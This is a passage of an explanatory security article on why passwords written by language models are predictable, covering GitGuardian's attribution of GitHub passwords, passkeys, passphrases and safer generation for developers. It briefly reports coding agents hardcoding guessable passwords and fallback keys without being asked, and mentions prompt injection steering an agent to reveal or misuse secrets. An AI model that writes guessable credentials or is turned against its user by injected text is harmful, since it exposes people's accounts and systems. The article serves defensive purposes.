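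The 35% can't be compared directly with the February list, in which 30 of Claude's 50 passwords (60%) were different, because repeats build up as a sample grows. A generator that picked at random from 100 equally likely passwords would give about 79% different ones in a sample of 50, but only about 43% in a sample of 200. The gap between 60% and 35% doesn't necessarily mean that Claude became more repetitive between the two tests.

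A perfect score doesn't make a generator safe either. A program that picked from about 29,000 passwords with equal probability would have about a 50% chance of producing 200 with no repeats. Its passwords would have less than 15 bits of entropy, and an attacker who had stolen a password's hash could try all 29,000 in a few millionths of a second if the hash function was fast. A program that added a different number to the end of "password" each time would also get a perfect score.

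Passwords from the same model often shared long sequences of characters even when the full passwords differed. `Gx#8dL` appeared in 96% of Llama 3.3 70B's passwords, and `x7#pL9` appeared in 65% of Mistral Medium 3.1's. An attacker who knows these six characters has far fewer left to guess.

The fragment `#kL9` appeared in passwords from Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI models, and `L2` in those from 10 of the 11 providers. Nearly all the models also followed the character order of Claude's most common password (capital letter, digit, symbol, lowercase letter), although some varied it slightly. GitGuardian did not investigate whether these similarities come from shared training text.

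### Why Claude's capital G disappeared

GitGuardian reports that its Claude Opus passwords always began with a lowercase letter. In Irregular's list, 30 of the 50 passwords began with a capital letter, 26 of them with G. The difference is too large to be chance, so the two companies must have asked for the passwords under different conditions.

Temperature can't fully explain why so many of the passwords begin with a capital letter. In Irregular's shorter runs, all ten passwords at a temperature of 0.0 did, as did seven of the ten at 1.0. With the same prompt, a setting between the two is unlikely to eliminate the initial capitals altogether.

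The wording of the prompt is a more likely explanation. Irregular asked only "Please generate a password", without a system prompt. GitGuardian doesn't publish its prompt, which may have specified a length or particular types of character. A system prompt could have had a similar effect.

A model's favourite answer can easily change with the prompt. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked to choose a random whole number from 1 to 100 chose 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model chose 37 in 52% of attempts.

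The prompt may also have made one of Claude's less common patterns the dominant one. A string that GitGuardian generated to resemble Opus 4.6's passwords begins with `k7$Lm9#`. Two passwords in Irregular's list begin with `k7#Lm9$`, which is the same sequence with the two symbols swapped.

### Recognising a model's passwords with a Markov chain

Irregular had suggested that passwords could reveal which model had written a piece of code. GitGuardian tested this with Markov chains, which predict each character from the one before it.

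Suppose a model has written four short passwords: `k7#L`, `k7#m`, `k7$L` and `k9#L`. A chain built from them would work like this:

- All four begin with k, so k has a probability of 1 as the first character.
- After k, a 7 appears three times and a 9 once, so their probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4.
- After 7, a # has a probability of 2/3 and a $ has 1/3. After 9, the next character is always #.
- After #, an L has a probability of 2/3 and an m has 1/3. After $, the next character is always L.

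To score a new password, the program multiplies the probabilities along it. For `k9#m`, which is not among the four examples, this gives:

1 × 1/4 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/12

A generator that picked four characters uniformly at random from a set of 70 would produce `k9#m` about once in 24 million attempts. The chain has detected a near-copy that a list of exact passwords would miss. Real chains usually also give a small probability to pairs missing from the sample, because otherwise one such pair would reduce the whole score to zero.

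The program identifies the model by comparing the scores from several chains. If a second model's chain gave `k9#m` a probability of 1/1,200, the first model would be 100 times as likely to have written it. If one of the two wrote the password and both were equally likely to begin with, there would be a 99% probability that it was the first.

GitGuardian built chains for selected models and for each provider or model family, plus a general one from all 8,000 passwords. On a second set of LLM-generated passwords, the chains identified the right model 55% of the time and the right provider 65% of the time. A random guess among 40 models would be right 2.5% of the time, so a single password clearly carries information about its source. But errors are too common for one password to prove which model wrote a piece of code.

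These accuracy figures cover only passwords written by a language model. Searching public code also requires telling those passwords apart from all the others, which is harder. GitGuardian reports that the general chain's "surprise" was on average half as high for an LLM-generated password as for a random or ordinary one. The difference is useful, but an average doesn't show how many ordinary passwords look like a model's.

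An attacker could use the same statistics to try the most likely passwords first. The toy chain above can produce only five passwords, and the most likely is `k7#L`, with a probability of 1/3. A chain built from a real model's output would produce a very long list, but the attacker could still start with the most probable strings. GitGuardian expects this to be much more efficient than brute force. It doesn't report how many new passwords its chains would find within a given number of guesses, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

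### The search of 34 million passwords on GitHub

GitGuardian then ran its chains on 34 million passwords it had observed on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It used three thresholds: identification by a model's chain with more than 75% confidence, identification by a provider's chain with more than 75% confidence, and reasonable predictability under the general chain. GitGuardian doesn't make clear whether a password had to meet all three, although it calls the approach conservative.

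The third threshold matters most for separating LLM-generated passwords from the rest. Comparing models always produces a best match, even for a password a person made up, so high confidence in one model over the others isn't enough to show that an LLM generated it.

The search classified about 28,000 passwords as LLM-generated, or 0.08% of the total. They appeared at an average rate of 1,500 a week.

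| Provider that the chains identified | Passwords | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7,951 | 28% |
| Qwen | 6,643 | 24% |
| Google | 3,184 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 2,812 | 10% |
| Amazon | 2,661 | 9% |
| Mistral | 1,710 | 6% |
| Meta | 1,498 | 5% |
| Cohere | 1,405 | 5% |
| DeepSeek | 182 | 0.6% |
| Microsoft | 91 | 0.3% |

The table does not reliably show which company's models write the most passwords. A model whose passwords follow very regular patterns is easier to recognise, which probably helps to explain Anthropic's lead. GitGuardian also found that the chains often confused similar models and providers. Amazon's total is almost as high as OpenAI's, which is surprising given how many more people use OpenAI's models.

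GitGuardian left out xAI, the developer of Grok, because its models often wrote passwords such as `P@ssw0rdS3cur3!2023`, and a chain built from these would also have matched many weak passwords that people chose themselves.

### How many of the 28,000 could be false alarms

Because so few of the 34 million passwords matched, even a tiny error rate could account for many of the matches. If the chains wrongly flagged one ordinary password in 10,000, they would produce about 3,400 false matches. An error rate of one in 2,000 would produce about 17,000, or 60% of all matches, and at about one in 1,200, every match could be false.

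GitGuardian compared its chains with random and ordinary passwords but did not publish a false-positive rate. If it had tested about 30,000 passwords that certainly didn't come from a language model and found no false alarms, that would have shown that the rate was probably below one in 10,000. Passwords published on GitHub before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have suited this test, since hardly any could have come from a chatbot.

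Some of the matches look convincing. One database password that GitGuardian printed, `Kx9mP2vQ8nR5tY7w`, has 16 different characters. It also shares the string `9mP2v` with the MariaDB password that a coding agent wrote in Irregular's tests. The chains' average confidence was highest for the Anthropic matches, at 92%, but this measures how well a password fits Anthropic's models, not how likely a person is to have written it.

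GitGuardian found about 8,700 commits (saved sets of changes to a project) containing a password that the chains attributed to Anthropic, and 41 of these commits named Claude as a co-author. GitGuardian takes this as confirmation that agents put their own passwords into code. The number is low partly because the co-author label is optional and many commits made with Claude's help don't carry it.

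Those 41 commits would be stronger evidence if GitGuardian had reported how often Claude's name appears on commits with other kinds of password. If it appears just as often on those, the 41 could be false alarms that happened to be in Claude's commits. Irregular's tests had already shown, though, that agents sometimes write such passwords.

The search could also have missed many LLM-generated passwords. The chains learned from one set of samples, and a different request can change the result considerably, as Claude's switch from capital to lowercase letters shows. They weren't designed to find secrets made of ordinary words, such as the `supersecretkey` that recurred in Invicti's AI-written applications. The search covered only public code, so it would miss a password that someone got from a chatbot for an email account. The true number could be lower or higher than 28,000.

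### Where the passwords were

Most of the suspected passwords were in JSON files, a common format for storing data, but many were in source code and configuration files. They also appeared in 1,800 `.env` files, which usually hold the settings and secrets that a program reads when it starts. Those in the `.env` files included encryption keys and passwords for outside services. A secret in such a file is more likely to be in use than one in a tutorial, although developers also publish `.env` files with sample values.

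GitGuardian found other such passwords in the addresses that programs use to connect to databases and websites. It concluded that a person had probably asked an AI for these passwords, unless a coding agent had set up the service. That is hard to rule out, because coding agents often set up services.

The search is most useful as a sign of how often models' passwords end up in code. It is less useful as a count of systems that attackers could enter only by guessing, because anyone can copy a working password from a public file. The greater concern is private code, where an attacker can't see the password but may be able to predict it.

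GitGuardian concluded that the problem is "not widespread" compared with the total number of leaked passwords. This conclusion is more credible because the company had a commercial reason to make the problem sound larger: it sells tools that look for secrets in code and recommends one of them in the same article.

For comparison, GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits in all of 2025. The search covered 34 million passwords from only five months, so the two totals must have been counted differently, and dividing one by the other wouldn't give a meaningful rate. But both suggest that people and programs were leaking secrets on a vast scale even without the patterns Irregular described.

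### Earlier searches for familiar fragments

Before GitGuardian's study, the evidence from public code came from simple text searches. Sky News reported 113 results on GitHub for `K9#mP`, a common opening in Claude's passwords, and 14 for `k9#vL`, which Gemini often used. Irregular searched for `k9#vL` and for `K7#mP9`, which came from two older Claude models, and found "dozens of results".

These fragments are very unlikely to turn up by chance. Even in a set of 34 million random 16-character passwords, the chance that at least one would contain `K9#mP` is only about one in five. The search results therefore almost certainly have some common source, but they don't show that 113 people are using Claude's passwords. Several results could be copies of the same file, and people could have copied an example from a website.

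Most of the results were harmless, according to Sky News. Coding agents had written them as placeholders, in documents about good security practice or in code for testing password strength. Irregular also found some in what it suspected were real servers or services, but neither report includes a number or any confirmation that the passwords worked.

Searching for a fragment gives fewer false alarms than GitGuardian's chains, but it finds only passwords that contain that exact text. For example, a search for `K9#mP` would miss every password in Irregular's main Claude list.

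### Breaches and newer models

Irregular, Sky News and GitGuardian report no breach traced to an LLM-generated password. Graeme Stewart of the security company Check Point told Sky News that the problem was avoidable and could be serious when things went wrong, but was not a case of "everyone is about to be hacked".

The lack of a known case is only partly reassuring. A correct guess looks much like an ordinary login, and an investigator who finds that an attacker used a valid password may never learn how its owner chose it. Attackers also have easier options, such as phishing or copying a password from public code.

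No published password tests seem to cover models as recent as Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5. The closest recent evidence is the August 2026 test of random strings by Guo and colleagues, which included only one Claude model, Opus 4.6. They warned against using even their improved method for security, because someone who knows the prompt may be able to predict the result.

Newer models might repeat passwords less often, or they might use a secure generator more often when they have access to one. This would be easy to test, since Irregular's main test needs only a one-sentence prompt and 50 new conversations.

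## Safer ways to create credentials, and whether AI companies can fix the problem

A password program has to turn random bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, into characters. If it divides each byte by 70 and uses the remainder to pick a character, it slightly favours 46 of the 70 characters in Irregular's set.

Suppose the program numbers the characters from 0 to 69, and N is number 13. The bytes 13, 83, 153 and 223 all leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 70, so N has a probability of 4/256, or 1.56%. Character number 60 comes only from the bytes 60, 130 and 200, so its probability is 3/256, or 1.17%. If the program discards every byte from 210 upwards, including 223, and draws again, each character comes from exactly three of the remaining 210 bytes.

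The general rule, for random numbers of b bits and a set of n characters, is to accept a number r only if:

r < 2^b − (2^b mod n)

Here "mod" means the remainder after division, so the limit for bytes and 70 characters is 256 − 46, or 210. The same rule works for choosing words from a list. *Qatsi* (2025) describes a program that recalculates passwords from a master secret instead of storing them. The program uses the rule to choose both characters and words. When choosing characters, it throws away 18% of the bytes, so a 16-character password takes about 20 bytes on average.

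Leaving out this step is a flaw, but a small one. The most likely 16-character passwords would each have a probability of 1 in 2⁹⁶, compared with 1 in 2⁹⁸ from an unbiased generator. By comparison, Claude's most common password came up more than a third of the time.

In *Towards Formal Verification of Password Generation Algorithms used in Password Managers*, Grilo, Ferreira and Almeida (2021) examined the source code of three popular generators. Chrome and KeePass both started from 64-bit numbers, which make the bias negligible, but they also discarded the few numbers that would cause it.

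When a website requires certain types of character, Chrome's generator picks the required ones first, fills the remaining places from the full set of allowed characters and shuffles the result. This makes some passwords more likely than others. If a two-character password of letters and digits must include a lowercase letter, "ab" is twice as likely as "a1", because either letter of "ab" could be the required one. The effect is harmless at normal lengths. With 16 characters and at least one of each type, the most likely passwords each have a probability of only about 1 in 2⁹⁷.

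Developers rarely need to write any of this themselves. *Fast Random Integer Generation in an Interval* (Lemire, 2018) describes standard functions in macOS, Go and Java that already remove the bias. Credentials also need a generator designed for security. Java's ordinary `Random` class produces an even spread but, like Python's `random` module, isn't designed for that purpose.

### Asking a chatbot to be more random

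Telling a chatbot to "be more random" adds no unpredictable bytes and doesn't make the characters equally likely. It only changes the text from which the model calculates its probabilities, so a different set of characters may become the most likely.

A reader of Schneier's blog had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate passwords in February 2026. The model didn't repeat a password, but the first 50 all began with a capital letter. GitGuardian later found the same pattern in every password from that model. After what the reader called "a gentle scolding", Claude produced passwords with a more even-looking mix of letters and charted the counts.

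Equal letter counts are weak evidence that passwords are unpredictable. If each password were the previous one with every letter moved one place along the alphabet, every letter could appear equally often, but anyone who knew one password could work out the others.

Claude then wrote the reader a Python script that used the `secrets` module, which was the most useful reply in the conversation. The script has to be run, though, because a chatbot that can't run code might make up a plausible output, which would be another LLM-generated password.

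### What users should do

Anyone who has used a password from a chatbot should replace it with one from a password manager, which can generate and store a different random password for each site. The exception is a password the chatbot created by running a secure generator, but most users can't easily confirm that.

In April 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stopped recommending passwords for services that offer passkeys, according to its *Leave passwords in the past*. It had held back from this change a year earlier because of problems with how services had implemented passkeys.

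To set up a passkey, the user's device or password manager creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key and gives the website the public one. At each login, the website sends a new random value, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The user doesn't have to make up a secret, so there is no password for a chatbot to generate. A thief who copies the website's records gets only public keys.

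Robert Hann of the security company Entrust also recommended passkeys to Sky News, which described them as "face and fingerprint ID". The face or fingerprint only unlocks the private key on the user's device.

Adding a passkey does not always remove the old password. If the website still accepts a password that Claude wrote, an attacker can guess it and log in without the passkey, so the user should change or delete that password.

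Where a service doesn't support passkeys, the NCSC recommends a password manager and two-step verification, which requires something besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone. An attacker who guesses the password would still need the code, although a fake website can be used to collect both.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) support most of this advice with rules for online services. Services that follow them must let people use password managers and must not require a mixture of character types. They must not make users change passwords on a schedule, but must force a change if there is evidence that a password is compromised. A user who replaces a chatbot's password with a random one therefore has no reason to change it regularly.

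Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told ITPro that organisations should ban public chatbots for security-sensitive tasks and require approved password managers. A ban would address employees asking chatbots for passwords, but not coding agents that generate passwords without being asked.

### How good a memorable phrase is

Sky News ended its article by advising people who can't use passkeys to pick a long, memorable phrase. But many people find the same phrases memorable, which weakens this advice.

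Bonneau and Ekaterina Shutova studied phrases that people had chosen for PayPhrase, a now-defunct Amazon system. Bonneau explained the work on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, and Schneier quoted the results in *The Security of Multi-Word Passphrases*. Using a dictionary of 20,000 phrases, the researchers found about 8,000 that people had picked. They very roughly estimated that the phrases gave 20 bits of security against an attacker trying to break into 1% of accounts, compared with under 10 bits for ordinary passwords. By this measure, the attacker would need about 10,000 guesses per account for phrases and at most about ten for passwords.

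Chosen phrases were therefore far better than chosen passwords, and good enough for a login that limits attempts. They would not protect the weakest accounts if someone stole the password hashes.

*Long Passphrases* (2021) tested only 39 longer phrases. It counted 59% as guessable using a list of 492,630 common English words. This is a very loose standard, since trying every seven-word combination from that list would take about 2¹³² guesses. A more realistic attack, which joined common word sequences such as "international conference" and "conference on", guessed none. Three phrases were strongly linked to the researchers' own institution, for example by a professor's name, and an attacker who knew where the user worked might try those.

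A phrase is much safer if a program or dice choose the words. The table assumes a 2,048-word list and an attacker who knows the list and can test 10 billion guesses per second against a stolen hash.

| Random words | Entropy | Average time to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 bits | 0.4 seconds |
| 4 | 44 bits | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 55 bits | 3 weeks |
| 6 | 66 bits | 117 years |
| 7 | 77 bits | 240,000 years |

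The NCSC has long promoted passwords made of three random words, which this attack would crack quickly. Kate R of the NCSC defended the advice in *The logic behind three random words* (2021), writing that such passwords are "strong enough for many purposes" and easier to remember than complex ones. If people build passwords in different ways, attackers have to try several methods. Almasi and Knottenbelt, of Imperial College London, found that a three-random-words policy can improve password security.

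ITPro's *Skip the three words thing* argued that the NCSC should simply tell people to use a password manager. Kate R agreed that password managers generate stronger passwords, but said too few people used them for the comparison to be helpful. The NCSC's 2026 advice puts passkeys and password managers first. The NCSC is gradually updating its older guidance, according to its *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in*.

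Random phrases are harder to remember than chosen ones. *Alice in Passphraseland* (2021) proposes drawing the words at random from a vocabulary the user already knows, such as the words in their own emails or in a favourite poet's work. This needn't weaken the phrase much if the vocabulary is large. Five words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 have about 50 bits of entropy, even if the attacker has the list.

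Most people need to memorise only a few passwords, such as the one that unlocks their password manager. Six or seven random words would be a good choice for that one. The manager can store the rest, so there is little reason to use phrases for them.

### What developers should do

Many secrets in software never have to be typed, so they can be long and completely random. Irregular recommends generating them with `openssl rand` or `/dev/random`, the operating system's random source. In Python, a program can call `secrets.choice` once for each character, which also avoids the bias problem.

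The program should read the secret from outside the code and should not start if the secret is missing. This would have prevented the guessable fallback keys that Irregular and Datadog found in code written by agents.

Irregular also tells developers to review AI-written code for hardcoded credentials. The reviewer should question every password, even those that look strong.

Security teams should then rotate any password that a language model may have written, replacing it everywhere it works. Deleting it from the file isn't enough, because the database will still accept it and the project's history will still contain it. Replacing a signing key also invalidates every token signed with the old key, which logs out legitimate users but also shuts out anyone who has forged a token.

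NIST's rules matter to developers who use an agent to build a login system. If a service assigns passwords to its users, it must choose them randomly, and recovery codes must come from an approved random generator. An agent that made up either would break the rules, even if every password or code looked different.

### Why agents need more than written instructions

Many coding agents read a file called AGENTS.md, where developers write instructions for a project. A line such as "always use `openssl rand` for passwords" is easy to add and probably helps. Irregular recommends such instructions only as a second measure, after technical controls that "prevent or override agent-generated passwords".

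An agent may not follow an instruction every time. In Irregular's tests, changing "generate" to "suggest" made two agents write the password themselves. If an agent used the right tool 99% of the time and created 1,000 credentials, about ten would be LLM-generated, and nobody would know which ones.

A technical control doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. For example, the software around the agent could check each file before saving it and reject any database password written out in full. The agent would have to write the name of a secret instead, and a separate program would generate its value. The check should reject every written-out password, since no program can reliably determine from the characters alone whether a string is random.

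GitGuardian's ggshield is a partial version of this. It scans the activity of agents such as Claude Code and Cursor for secrets. It would catch a hardcoded key more reliably than a predictable password that an agent types into a website.

### Whether the problem is fixable

Irregular calls the weakness of passwords written directly by a model "unfixable by prompting or temperature adjustments". Several readers of Schneier's blog thought the problem would be easy to fix. One pointed out that language models used to be bad at arithmetic, and expected a good model to learn to use the computer's source of randomness. Another thought tools had already solved the problem.

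Irregular is describing passwords generated by an LLM, while its critics are describing those generated by a tool. As a third reader replied, the tool's passwords would be bad if the tool were bad.

Irregular agrees with its critics about the remedy. It recommends that AI companies train their models to prefer secure generation, and its co-founder Dan Lahav told Sky News that models should use a tool for random passwords, much as a person uses a calculator. Irregular's word "unfixable" is reasonable for a chatbot without tools, but a prompt can help an agent that has them.

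Better training might also make a model's own choices more even, and Irregular's statement doesn't rule this out. But that would be of little use, because a secure generator already chooses evenly and is much easier to check.

The hard part is getting the model to call a password generator every time. One of Schneier's readers suggested that AI companies replace password-like strings in their training data with instructions to call a generator. This might make models less likely to write passwords themselves, but companies would still need to train models without a generator to decline and recommend a password manager.

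Companies could measure their progress fairly cheaply. If an agent used a secure generator in all of 300 separate test runs, its true failure rate on that kind of request would probably be below 1%. The tests would need to include requests that never mention a password, such as setting up a database, because developers are least likely to check those cases.

### Strong passwords that the model can see

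A password from a secure generator is hard to guess, but it can still be exposed if an AI agent runs the generator. When an agent runs `openssl rand`, the result normally comes back as text for the model to read. If the model runs on a company's servers, the agent sends the password there, and it may also save the password in a log on the developer's computer. GitGuardian describes a password from a chatbot as leaked "before even reaching the developer's machine".

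That wording is strong, since sending a password to an AI company is not the same as publishing it. But the password has gone to more places than necessary, and a prompt injection attack could later make the agent reveal it.

The agent can avoid this by never reading the value. In one possible design:

1. The agent asks a vault, a program that stores secrets, to create a database password.
2. The vault generates the password, stores it and returns only a name, such as `database-password`.
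3. The agent writes that name in the configuration file.
4. When the application starts, it uses its own permission to fetch the password from the vault.

The agent must not have permission to read the stored value, or an attacker could tell it to do so. Sending the output of `openssl rand` to a file instead of the screen gives weaker protection, because an agent that can create the file can usually read it too.

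1Password's login feature for Claude, which ITPro described as "zero-exposure", already does something similar for existing passwords.

Hiding the password from an agent doesn't prevent every misuse. One of Schneier's readers warned that an agent under an attacker's influence is still a "confused deputy", meaning a program that has legitimate access and uses it for the wrong person. An agent that is logged in to someone's email could forward private messages without knowing the password. The vault still limits the damage, since the attacker can't take the password and use it later. Preventing the misuse requires other measures, such as restricting what the agent can do or asking the user to approve sensitive actions.

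### How urgent it is, and what the companies have said

Lahav told Sky News that anyone who had used an AI to make a password should change it "immediately", and that too few people knew about the problem. Graeme Stewart of Check Point did not think the problem was a general emergency and called it "one of the rare security issues with a simple fix".

Both can be right, because Lahav was addressing people who already have such a password and Stewart was judging the danger to everyone. Replacing a password takes a few minutes, so there is little reason to wait for evidence of attacks. Someone with several to replace should start with their email password, since the account can often be used to reset the others, and any password they have used on more than one site. Developers should start with signing keys and the passwords for databases exposed to the internet.

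Google and Anthropic declined to comment to Sky News. Sky News had also contacted OpenAI, but its article includes no response from the company.

None of the three companies appears to have since announced that its chatbot will always use a secure generator for passwords, or will decline to write a password when it has no generator. A model update could have changed the behaviour without an announcement, but users could not easily tell.
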